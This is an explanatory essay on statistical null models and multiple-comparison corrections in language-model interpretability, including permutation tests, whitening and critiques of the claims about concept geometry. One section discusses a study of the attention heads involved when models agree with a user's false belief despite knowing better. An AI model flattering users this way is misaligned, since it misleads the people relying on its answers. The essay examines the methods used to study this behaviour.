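*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) builds a null that keeps the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix but replaces its principal components with random ones. The paper tests an idea from Park and colleagues (2024), who argued that the right geometry for concepts comes from the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns a model's final activation into token scores. If they are right, whitening with the covariance of these rows, which means rescaling the space so that the rows vary equally in every direction, should make concept directions easier to transfer from one language to another.

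Acharya and colleagues whitened the space of each language in a pair, found the rotation that best aligned the two spaces, and used it to map the concept direction from one language to the other. They repeated this with fake covariance matrices that had the true eigenvalues but randomly rotated eigenvectors. Over 17 models and four language pairs, the real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and the fake whitening in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference). The real whitening improved the cosine with the target direction by only 0.0009 on average. The specific directions of the covariance therefore made no measurable difference, but neither kind of whitening helped much, so there was little benefit to explain.

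A separate analysis in the same paper produced its main finding, that concept directions avoid the high-variance directions. The researchers took 27 concepts, such as male–female and verb endings, and computed a direction for each by subtracting the average activations of paired words. They then added up the components of the unembedding variance, largest first, until those components held half of the direction's squared length, and recorded the fraction of the variance covered. This fraction averaged 0.926 for concepts and 0.758 for random directions. Random directions score above 0.5 because they are spread evenly over the components, and the first half of the components holds more than half the variance.

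That gap appears in 14 of the 17 models. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, concepts and random directions scored almost the same, and in OLMoE-1B-7B concepts scored lower than random directions. The paper's other statistic, a signed area that is negative when a direction leans towards the tail, is negative in all 17 models. But random directions also have negative values, from −0.16 to −0.21 in the Qwen models, so a negative value alone is not evidence that concepts avoid the dominant directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, linear probe directions scored −0.185 and random ones −0.175.

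The finding is also limited evidence about activations, because the spectrum is that of the unembedding matrix, and the activations' covariance may have different dominant directions. The language probes of Holmström and colleagues are more direct evidence that directions in which activations vary little can contain useful information, though they cover only one kind of information.

### The repairs and what each one costs

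Researchers can either change the activations until the isotropic null fits, or change the null until it fits the activations. The choice matters a great deal. For the example with ten dominant directions in 4,096 dimensions, the chance spread of a cosine is:

| Null | Spread | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | 0.016 | Dimension |
| Entries of one vector shuffled | 0.016 | The vector's set of values |
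| One vector randomly rotated | 0.016 | The vector's length |
| Two covariance-matched vectors | 0.15 | The full covariance |
| Random directions within the top ten components | 0.32 | The dominant subspace |

Centring subtracts the mean from every activation. It leaves distances between activations unchanged, but it removes anything that all the inputs share, including any concept present in every one of them, and the result depends on which inputs went into the mean. Centring also pushes cosines below zero in small sets. If N vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(N − 1), which is −0.17 for seven weekdays, so slightly negative cosines among seven centred vectors are a consequence of centring. Directions made by subtracting one activation from another, such as most steering vectors, need no centring because the mean cancels, but they are still affected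 by the uneven covariance.

Whitening rotates the centred activations onto their principal components, divides each component by its standard deviation √λᵢ, and rotates back, which is the same as multiplying by Σ^(−1/2). Cosines then follow the isotropic formula. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* found that cosines between whitened word embeddings have the predicted normal distribution with variance 1/d.

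But whitening also enlarges whatever lies in the low-variance tail, including noise. In the example, it stretches each tail direction 20 times more than a dominant one. It also needs many activations. A sample of 1,012 sentences gives at most 1,011 non-zero eigenvalues, so in a 4,096-dimensional model the remaining directions appear to have no variance, and whitening would divide by zero. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue, but the size of the constant can affect the result. Whitening can itself make directions orthogonal, which is a problem for claims that a model arranges its concepts at right angles.

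Covariance-matched draws change the null distribution and leave the activations as they are. Each draw is a vector of independent standard normal numbers multiplied by Σ^(1/2), with the mean added if the claim is about activations rather than directions.

Results also depend on how the random draws are used. Heimersheim and Mendel measured GPT-2's sensitivity by stepping from an activation towards a covariance-matched random one. The difference between the two contains the negative of the original activation, so each step partly erased the information the model was using. Lee and Heimersheim later stepped along the difference between two random draws instead, and the model's output changed less. Heimersheim and Mendel had also found that steps towards real activations disturbed the model more than steps towards matched random ones, which suggested that the model is especially sensitive to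 real features. But when Lee and Heimersheim stepped along the difference between two real activations, the effect was nearly the same as for the difference between two random draws. At least in layer 6 of GPT-2, the clusters that the Gaussian draws lack had little effect.

Another way to match the covariance is to use real activations instead of a Gaussian. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds 40 random directions from differences between the activations of unrelated prompts, and describes them as its most stringent baseline. They differ from a concept direction only in that the pairs have no concept in common. If the concept direction is an average over many pairs, the null direction should average over the same number of unrelated pairs, because averaging blurs the clusters that a single difference retains.

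Drawing random directions inside the top k principal components restricts the null to the subspace where the activations vary most. Some steering studies use the components themselves as controls. However, the analyst must choose k, and both approaches exclude the low-variance tail, which held the language information in several of the multilingual models. Deleting the top components from the activations is no safer. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) gives a four-dimensional example in which removing the dominant subspace makes the remaining variance even more uneven, because one surviving direction has about a thousand times the variance of the other.

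Coordinates can be shuffled in two ways. The first shuffles the entries of one vector before comparing it with another. If the entries of each vector average zero, the cosine then has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√(d − 1), however uneven the spectrum, so this amounts to the isotropic null. The second shuffles each coordinate separately across inputs. This preserves every coordinate's mean and variance, so the few outlying coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found stay in place, but it loses any dominant direction that combines many coordinates.

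Randomly rotating a single vector also reproduces the isotropic null. Random rotation is more useful for claims about a whole covariance matrix, as in the test by Acharya and colleagues, because it preserves the spectrum exactly. Effective dimension depends only on the spectrum, so it cannot settle whether a particular direction is unusual. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* shows that IsoScore*, a popular measure of evenness, depends only on the ratio that defines d_eff, so two layers with the same spectrum and completely different dominant directions get the same score.

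### When a matched null is too strict

The covariance Σ of real activations includes the variation that the concept itself causes. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs have some property, such as being written in French, and their average activation differs from that of the other inputs by a vector δ. The property then contributes p(1 − p)δδᵀ to Σ. Random vectors drawn with covariance Σ therefore tend to align with δ, and this tendency is stronger when δ is larger.

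For example, suppose one concept accounts for 30% of the total variance and the rest is spread thinly over many directions. A researcher estimates the concept's direction on a second dataset and finds a cosine of 0.7 with the first estimate. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 45 standard deviations under the isotropic null. Yet about 13% of covariance-matched draws would reach ±0.7, so the result would not be significant at the 0.05 level, even though the two datasets agree on the direction. This happens because the covariance used to build the null includes the variance from the concept itself.

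The problem gets worse when the null is estimated from only a few points. If David and Fomin had drawn random centroids with the covariance of their seven real ones, the draws would have lain in the same few dimensions as the ring, so a claim that the centroids lie close to a plane could never have passed the test. Shuffling the labels avoids this because it keeps the points fixed and tests only whether each day is in the right place.

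One remedy is to compute the covariance within each group, subtracting the French mean from French inputs and the other mean from the rest, so that δ drops out. This works only if the labels are right, and it does not remove variance from correlated properties the researcher did not label, such as text length. Another remedy is to estimate the covariance from text in which the concept does not vary, though such text may differ in other ways. The within-group version can help explain why a cosine beats the isotropic null but loses to the ordinary matched null. If the cosine beats the within-group null, the concept's own variance probably caused the loss, whereas a second loss probably reflects dominant directions unrelated to the concept.

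## Searching many neurons, layers and directions

The nulls described so far suit a single vector or neuron that the researcher chose in advance. Many findings instead come from scoring every neuron, attention head or layer and reporting the best match. The researcher then has to repeat the whole search for each null sample. This gives a maximum-statistic null, which is the distribution of the best score when there is nothing to find.

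### The best of many chance scores

Suppose a model has 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, and a researcher runs 300 texts through it, half of them angry and half calm. The researcher correlates the activity of each of the 131,072 neurons with the angry/calm label. If no neuron carries any information about anger, each correlation has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√299, or 0.058, and any correlation beyond ±0.113 has a p-value below 0.05. About 6,550 neurons pass that threshold by chance. If the neurons are independent, the strongest correlation is about 0.26 in absolute value. Its p-value, calculated as if that neuron were the only one tested, is about 5 in a million.

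A simple rule gives the approximate size of the best chance score. If N scores each follow a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the largest is at most √(2 ln N). To see why, take any positive number s. Then

exp(s · E[max]) ≤ E[exp(s · max)] ≤ E[exp(s · X₁)] + … + E[exp(s · X_N)] = N exp(s²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers never exceeds their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[max] ≤ ln(N)/s + s/2, and this bound is smallest when s = √(2 ln N). The bound doesn't require independence, so it also holds for correlated neurons.

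A search that accepts either positive or negative correlations has 2N candidates. For the 131,072 neurons, the rule gives √(2 ln 262,144) ≈ 5.0 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.29. Independent neurons would produce a slightly lower value, 0.26.

The same thing happens when a researcher looks for the closest match to one vector in a large set of directions, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the highest cosine to expect when all the directions are random.

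| Random directions searched | Expected best, in standard deviations | √(2 ln N) | Best cosine at d = 4,096 | Best cosine at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 3,200 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 65,536 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The best score expected by chance grows slowly with the size of the search, so a strong effect can still stand out from chance after a very large search. The dimension of the space matters more. Researchers who reduce activations to 100 principal components before looking for matches should expect the best of only 3,200 random directions to reach a cosine of 0.35.

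These figures assume isotropic directions. In the earlier example with ten dominant directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 65,536 covariance-matched draws would have a cosine of about 0.5 with a typical activation.

### A dead salmon and voodoo correlations

Brain imaging faced this problem before interpretability did, because a scan divides the brain into many small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each one. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon, in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. According to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), they showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. The standard analysis of the time found voxels that appeared to respond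 to the photographs.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass even a threshold of p = 0.001 by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removed the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. According to the poster, researchers often ignore this correction, though Bennett said in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that the poster was aimed at the minority who still reported uncorrected results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the study, reproduces the error on a language model with random weights.

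A search also exaggerates the size of the effects it finds. In 2009, Vul and colleagues criticised studies that selected voxels for their correlation with a personality or behavioural measure and then reported the strength of that correlation on the same data. Statisticians call this practice circular analysis. The phrase "voodoo correlations" comes from this dispute.

Suppose the researcher with 131,072 uninformative neurons keeps every neuron whose correlation with the label across the 300 texts exceeds 0.2 in absolute value. About 65 qualify, with an average absolute correlation of 0.21. The researcher flips the sign of the negatively correlated ones and averages all 65 into an "anger score". On the same texts, this score has a correlation of about 0.87 with the label, because every selected neuron correlates with the label on those texts and averaging cancels most of their other variation.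 On 300 new texts, the score's expected correlation with the label is zero.

### The maximum-statistic null

A family-wise error is one or more false positives anywhere in a search. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, points out that such an error occurs exactly when the largest score passes the threshold. So a threshold that the largest chance score passes only 5% of the time gives the whole search a 5% error rate.

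Westfall and Young described a way to find this threshold by shuffling in 1993. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, explained the approach to brain-imaging researchers. Applied to the neurons, it works as follows:

1. Score every neuron against the real labels, using the absolute correlation.
2. Shuffle the labels once across the 300 texts.
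3. Rescore all 131,072 neurons against this one shuffled list, and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. For each neuron, count how many of the recorded maxima are at least as large as its real score. Add 1 and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the neuron's corrected p-value.

The researcher has to run the model only once because the shuffles reuse the stored activations. Each shuffle takes one matrix-vector multiplication.

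Crosse and colleagues illustrate the effect with simulated data in which two groups of 30 observations differ on the first ten of 20 variables. Ordinary t-tests also found a significant difference on variable 20, where none existed. After comparison with the shuffled maxima, this false positive was no longer significant, but the real difference on the first variable still was, with a corrected p-value of 0.0008.

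*Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* reports a larger test on data from real mice. The test repeatedly divided normal mice into two groups and compared their brain maps pixel by pixel, so every positive result was false. Permutation always achieved the target family-wise error rate of 5%, while a method based on Gaussian random field theory, which calculates the threshold from a formula, had an error rate of 62% when applied to individual pixels.

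The shuffled scores must be on the same scale for every neuron. If the researcher used the raw difference in mean activation instead of the correlation, a neuron whose activity varied 100 times more than the others' would have the highest score in almost every shuffle, and no other neuron could pass the resulting threshold.

The labels must also be exchangeable. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) lists this, or errors with a symmetric distribution, as the condition for exact control. If the 300 texts were passages from 30 books, with each book entirely angry or entirely calm, the researcher would need to shuffle the labels of whole books.

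### Why all the neurons share one shuffle

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 131,072 neurons, a neuron is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/131,072, or about 4 in 10 million. This works because the probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the tests' individual false-positive probabilities. If the neurons are independent, the sum nearly equals that probability, and Bonferroni and the maximum-statistic null both give a correlation threshold of 0.29.

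The activities of real neurons are highly correlated. If 1,000 neurons always had the same activity, testing all of them would amount to one test, but Bonferroni would still correct for 1,000. The maximum-statistic null accounts for the correlation because each shuffle changes only the labels and is shared by all neurons. Similar neurons therefore get similar chance scores, and their maximum tends to be lower than it would be if they were independent. Shuffling the labels separately for each neuron would remove this similarity and raise the threshold to about the Bonferroni level.

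Suppose the 131,072 neurons overlap so much that their largest chance correlation behaves like that of 1,000 independent neurons. The threshold then falls from Bonferroni's 0.29 to 0.23, so a neuron with a correlation of 0.25 would now pass.

The same principle applies to searches that proceed in steps, such as building a circuit by repeatedly adding the most useful component. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, used a stepwise search to infer which parts of a network influence which. At each step, their algorithm picks the candidate that adds the most information about the target and compares it with the best candidate from randomised data, so the null repeats the selection. The search stops when the best remaining candidate is not significant.

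### Holm, false discovery rates and fresh data

Holm's method improves on Bonferroni by gradually relaxing the threshold. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. It detects at least as much as Bonferroni, but in a large search it rarely detects much more. After 100 neurons have passed, the threshold is only 0.08% looser. Crosse and colleagues consider both methods overly conservative.

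False-discovery-rate control limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, rather than trying to prevent any false positive. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/N, and reports the first k. If 1,000 of the 131,072 neurons pass, the weakest needs a correlation of only about 0.20, and up to 50 of the 1,000 are false positives on average. That error rate is reasonable for a list of candidates that the researcher will test further, but it gives little assurance about any one neuron on the list.

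In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons in image classifiers into clusters based on the network's weights or correlated activity. They compared each cluster with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. With 19 random sets, no cluster can have a p-value below 1/20, so no single cluster could remain significant after correction for multiple tests. They instead combined the clusters' percentiles into one p-value per network and applied Benjamini and Hochberg's method across networks and measures. Clusters were important to the network's performance more often than expected by chance, but their average importance was not always greater than that of random sets.

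The most direct way to avoid circular analysis is to search on one set of texts and measure the highest-scoring candidate on another. The second measurement is a single test, so it needs no correction, and the search does not inflate its estimate of the effect's size. A maximum-statistic null does not prevent that inflation. For example, if a neuron's true correlation is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.29, the neuron can pass only when its measured correlation is too high.

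Splitting the data can cause the search to miss neurons with real correlations. With 150 texts for the search, the best of 131,072 uninformative neurons has a correlation of about 0.36, so a neuron with a true correlation of 0.25 will usually rank below it and not reach the second stage. Taking the top 100 neurons forward and correcting for 100 tests makes this less likely.

### Four attention heads in Gemma 4

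In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) is unusually open about how many candidates were searched. The study covers the 192 attention heads in six layers of Google's language model Gemma 4 31B. Attention heads are the parallel units in an attention layer, and each has its own pattern of which tokens it draws information from.

Bektursun gave each head a copying score, which measures how strongly it attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. Bektursun also trained a small interface that let the frozen layers perform four non-language tasks, such as copying bit strings, then switched off the heads one at a time. Four heads mattered most for these tasks, and all four were among the top 38 by copying score.

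If the two measurements were unrelated, the chance of this would be

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) ≈ 0.0013

However, Bektursun could also have used another attention score or a cut-off other than 38. To allow for this, Bektursun kept the four heads fixed, shuffled the attention scores across the 192 heads 10,000 times, and allowed the same choices of score and cut-off for each shuffle.

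| Choices open to each shuffle | p-value |
|---|---|
| Copying score, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three attention scores, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Copying score, best of top 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0037 |
| Best of three scores and three cut-offs | 0.0133 |

Most of these values can be checked by hand. Any head in the top 30 is also in the top 50, so searching over three cut-offs gives the same value as using only the loosest, which is 0.0042 by the formula. Three unrelated scores would triple this to 0.0126, close to the reported 0.0133. By the same reasoning, the second row should be about 0.004, so its value of 0.0013 looks too low unless the three scores nearly coincide, which seems unlikely given the last row.

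The p-value rose tenfold and stayed below 0.05, but the test does not account for one choice. Five different heads came first or second on the four tasks, and the fifth ranked only 114th on the copying score. Bektursun reports a 0.006 chance of at least four of the five heads ranking in the top 38. Allowing for the loosest cut-off and three unrelated scores raises this to about 0.05, which makes the result borderline.

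### Shuffling heads within their layers

Three of Bektursun's four heads are in layer 27. If heads in that layer tended to score highly on everything, the two measurements would agree even if copying words and copying bits were unrelated. Shuffling scores across all six layers cannot rule this out, because it mixes scores from different layers as well as breaking the pairing between the two measurements.

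Pandey (2026) uses a stricter shuffle in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. The paper tests whether the attention heads involved when a model agrees with a user's false belief are also involved when it judges a false statement. For each task, using different questions, Pandey ranked every head by how much its output changed between the right and wrong versions of a prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15. Two random sets of 15 would share about one.

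This chance figure assumes that important heads could be anywhere in the model. Gemma-2-2B has 8 heads in each of 26 layers. If the top 15 heads for both tasks were always in the same four layers, two random sets of 15 from those 32 heads would share about seven on average. Pandey therefore shuffled the heads only within their layers, which keeps the number of important heads in each layer the same. The real overlap was larger than in all 10,000 shuffles for each of the eight models that Pandey tested this way. Pandey did not run this test on Phi-4, the model with the smallest share of overlapping heads (40%).

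The layer-stratified shuffle rules out clustering by layer, but some heads may also produce large changes on any task. Pandey checked this with other tasks and found that rankings for unrelated sentiment and topic tasks overlapped 4 to 7 times more than chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve judging correctness. The useful baseline for the shared heads is therefore several times higher than chance.

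A tiny p-value can be misleading, as it was for Gemma-3-27B. The model's head rankings for the two tasks shared 8 of their top 15 heads, about 70 times the overlap expected by chance, with p below 10⁻¹⁵. But heads in the first layer have outputs about 100 times larger than those in other layers, so they dominate any ranking by size. The top heads' output directions for the two tasks had an average cosine of only 0.06, and Pandey left the model out of the head-by-head analysis.

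Pandey also repeated the search on a second set of questions. The top 15 heads for agreeing with the user in Gemma-2-2B were the same, as were 61 of the top 72 in Llama-3.3-70B. This is good evidence that the rankings are stable, but it doesn't show whether the heads are specific to false statements, since heads with large outputs would also rank highly on both sets.

### Looking for grandmother cells

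A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave the model hospital emergency records for four prediction tasks and compared its 2,304 neurons with groups of diagnosis codes.

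For each neuron and concept, Knauer and Rodner calculated the share of neurons whose activity is at least as informative about the concept as that neuron's. The negative logarithm of this share is the neuron's surprisal. With 2,304 neurons, the best neuron for a concept has a surprisal of log 2,304, or 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is that concept's share of the neuron's total surprisal over all concepts. A neuron with a selectivity of 1 would stand out for one concept and rank last for all the others.

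If neurons and concepts are unrelated, each neuron's surprisals behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution. With C concepts, the probability that a selectivity is at least s is then (1 − s)^(C−1). To account for searching over N neurons, C concepts and two measures, Knauer and Rodner multiplied the smaller of the p-values for surprisal and selectivity by 2NC.

This correction makes the surprisal test impossible to pass. The test's p-value is a rank among N neurons, so it is at least 1/N. The correction multiplies it by 2NC, so the corrected value is at least 2C, which is above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the outcome.

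The best pair was significant in two of the four tasks. One neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital abnormalities when the model predicted transfers to intensive care (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶), and another had 0.62 for transport accidents when it predicted hospital admission (p = 0.0057). Both would remain significant after a further correction for the four tasks. In the other two tasks, the p-values were 0.89 and 1.00. Since no neuron had a selectivity above 0.73, Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no true grandmother cells.

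Bonferroni's correction works under any dependence between tests, but only if each p-value is right. The formula for selectivity assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different diagnoses are independent, which may not hold for diagnoses that tend to occur together. Three of the four best pairs also involved transport accidents, which could reflect something about that code instead of the neurons. A maximum-statistic null would avoid the independence assumption. The researchers would shuffle the patients while keeping each patient's diagnoses together, recompute every selectivity, and record the largest value from each shuffle.

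### Choices that go uncounted

A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the tests that the researcher includes in it. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, written for a brain-imaging consortium, recommends counting every type of measurement and every hypothesis as well as every voxel. In an interpretability study, the count would include every prompt wording, token position, layer and threshold that the researchers tried. Five prompt templates, four token positions, 32 layers and three thresholds make 1,920 analyses, and about 96 of them would have p < 0.05 even if there were no real effect.

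Many of these analyses overlap, so multiplying the p-value by 1,920 would overcorrect. The maximum-statistic null accounts for the overlap, as it does for overlapping neurons. For each shuffle, the researcher runs all 1,920 analyses and keeps the best result. If the scores are on different scales, the researcher can first convert each one to a p-value and then keep the smallest.

Studies often test layers one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Pandey measured how far each layer's activations favoured the correct answer, and compared trials in which the model resisted the user with those in which it gave in. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference exceeded the 95th percentile of 1,000 label shuffles at 25 of 81 layers, compared with about four expected by chance. But each layer starts from the previous layer's activations, so a chance difference at one layer usually continues into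 the next, and the 25 layers could reflect only a few independent results. Comparing the largest difference at any layer with the largest in each shuffle would give one p-value for the whole model.

Researchers can also fail to account for their choice of control. Bektursun trained a new interface around Gemma's frozen layer 26 to control a simulated robot, then switched off one head in that layer. The success rate fell from 63% to 10%. Switching off a control head from the same layer reduced it only to 47%, so the first head appeared 3.2 times as important. But when Bektursun tested all 32 heads in the layer, the average drop was 26 percentage points, and three heads caused a larger drop than the first. Its rank among the 32 heads gives a p-value of 4/32, or 0.125. The head caused a larger drop than the control in all five training runs of the interface, but the ratio averaged 1.8.

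Researchers make some choices after seeing the results, and a shuffle cannot repeat those choices if nobody recorded them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in which different research groups analysed the same brain-imaging dataset to answer the same question and reached different results. Psychologists responded to similar problems with preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data.

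When preregistration is impractical, researchers can report the result for every option. Pandey did this for the number of top heads, using six values from 5 to 50 on ten models. The overlap had a p-value below 0.001 in every case, so the conclusion did not depend on the cut-off. But those p-values came from the unstratified calculation, so the layer-stratified result might still depend on the cut-off.

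## Test case: orthogonal hierarchies and polytopes of concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the vectors for general and specific concepts meet at right angles in a precise sense. They also found that categories form simplices, which generalize triangles and tetrahedra. A public dispute over the paper's baselines followed that year. Critics produced the same pictures from random lists of words, and Park, Choe and colleagues then added controls.

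### The claim

Park and colleagues studied the rows γ(y) of the unembedding matrix, whose inner products with the final activation are the token scores. Multiplying every row by an invertible matrix and the activation by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves the scores unchanged. Adding the same vector to every row changes every score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The model's behaviour therefore does not determine the angles between the rows, and researchers have to choose coordinates before measuring them.

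In the earlier work that Acharya and colleagues tested, Park, Choe and Veitch had proposed coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are orthogonal. They call the inner product in these coordinates the causal inner product and estimate it by whitening the rows:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

The vector ℓ_w for a concept w, such as *animal*, should have the same positive inner product with g(y) for every token y that names an animal, and an inner product of zero for every other token. Adding ℓ_w to an activation then makes animal words more likely as a group without changing the odds of one animal against another. For a child concept z of w, such as *mammal*, Park and colleagues prove that

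ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0

The step from the parent vector to the child vector is perpendicular to the parent, so if the parent has length 3 and the child has length 5, the step has length 4.

The argument for simplices assumes that a model can assign any mixture of probabilities to mammals, birds and fish. If the three concept vectors lay on one line, moving along it could not raise the probability of fish without changing the odds of mammals against birds. So the vectors must form a triangle, and by the same reasoning k such categories form a simplex with k corners. Complex concepts are represented by larger polytopes that combine simplices.

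Park and colleagues tested this on 957 concepts, 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs, from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. Their main model was Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, and they repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each ℓ_w with linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words have a large average relative to their spread. The result is similar to the plain average of the whitened word vectors, which the calculations below use because it is easier to analyse. Across the hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from it to the child's vector was close to zero.

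### Nonsense categories and untrained word vectors

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post, raised the first objection by running the original code on two new sets of words written by ChatGPT. One set sorts emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. The other has five meaningless categories, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". Plots of both sets showed right angles much like those for animals, and the meaningless categories also formed a simplex.

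Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues expanded the post into *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, published in the ICLR 2025 blog track. They replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers and again found orthogonal hierarchies and polytopes. They conclude that the original results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and give two reasons, one about whitening and one about simplices.

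Whitening a small set of vectors with their own covariance makes them orthogonal, whatever they were before. Put n linearly independent vectors into the columns of a d × n matrix X, with n at most d, and leave the mean in place for now. The singular value decomposition gives X = USVᵀ, where the columns of U are orthonormal, S is diagonal with positive entries, and V is an n × n orthogonal matrix. The matrix of second moments is XXᵀ/n = US²Uᵀ/n, and its inverse square root, on the subspace that the vectors span, is √n US⁻¹Uᵀ. The whitened vectors are therefore

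Y = √n US⁻¹Uᵀ · USVᵀ = √n UVᵀ

and their inner products are YᵀY = n VUᵀUVᵀ = n I. Every pair is orthogonal and every vector has the same length. If one subtracts the mean first, as Park and colleagues do, the vectors sum to zero and every pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1). With 1,000 vectors that is −0.001, and the points form a perfectly regular simplex.

Orthogonal word vectors of equal length L satisfy the hierarchy theorem for any nested word lists, whatever the words are. Suppose the parent is the average of N word vectors and the child is the average of n of those N. The inner product of child and parent is L²/N, which is also the parent's squared length, so the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent.

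The proof does not apply exactly to Gemma, which has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. When n exceeds d, whitening cannot make all the vectors orthogonal, but it still controls the typical cosine. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For Gemma, the typical cosine between whitened vectors is 0.022 in magnitude, the same as the isotropic 1/√d, regardless of training. Individual pairs of related words can still have high cosines, because they are a tiny fraction of all pairs. Whitening therefore guarantees that two arbitrary concepts look nearly orthogonal, which undermines the evidence that independent concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product. Lee, Canby and colleagues accept this criticism in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The criticism does not settle the parent–child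 result, which depends on related words.

### Why a few points always form a simplex

A set of k points forms a simplex if no point lies in the flat space through the others. Three points must not share a line, and four must not share a plane. If random points are drawn one at a time from any distribution with a density in d dimensions, the flat space through the first j points, with j at most d, has dimension j − 1 and therefore zero volume. The next point falls into it with probability zero. In Gemma's 2,048-dimensional space, any collection of up to 2,049 random points is therefore a simplex with probability one, so finding that four kinds of animal form a tetrahedron provides no evidence of structure.

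Finding that every concept vector is a corner of the polytope is also uninformative, because a random vector almost never falls inside the polytope formed by others. If z lies in the convex hull of x₁, …, x_k, it is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Then z · z is the same weighted average of the inner products xᵢ · z, so at least one xᵢ must satisfy xᵢ · z ≥ ‖z‖². Its cosine with z is at least ‖z‖/‖xᵢ‖. Even if every xᵢ were twice as long as z, this cosine would have to be at least 0.5, which has a probability below 2 exp(−256) per point by the tail bound for random directions. It would take around 10¹¹¹ random points to make it likely.

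The plots also look convincing because Park and colleagues drew the polytopes with vectors estimated from all the words in each category, including the words in the plot. Suppose a category consists of 100 random whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Each word contributes a hundredth of the category's average, which in so many dimensions is enough to shift the average noticeably towards that word. On a scale where the category's corner is at 1, its own words project to 1 ± 0.22 and other words to 0 ± 0.22. Random categories therefore produce tight clusters at the corners of a simplex.

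### The reply, one control at a time

Kiho Park, the paper's first author, agreed in a public reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and said that a revised version included them. But he disputed the critics' plot of joy and sadness. They had plotted joy words in the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, so the plot contained no vector for joy. Park estimated a joy vector and found that its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference vector, sadness minus joy, was 0.68.

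The value of 0.68 is not very informative, because two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71. The 0.22 is ten times the isotropic spread, so joy and sadness share a component, as the theory predicts for two kinds of emotion. The critics had expected them to point in opposite directions. Park et al. argued that the theory does not predict this, because some contexts make both kinds of word likely. The critics remained concerned that steering a model away from joy would not move it towards sadness.

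The revised paper tests the hierarchy against random parents and against shuffled word vectors, which are the same vectors reassigned to random tokens. The table compares the results for Gemma with those expected from vectors unrelated to meaning.

| Cosine measured | Gemma | Unrelated word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and the step to its child, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Same, with a random concept in place of the parent | Far from 0 | About −0.7 |
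| Same as the first row, but each concept uses its own random 70% of words | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Two children of one parent | Positive | Near 0 |

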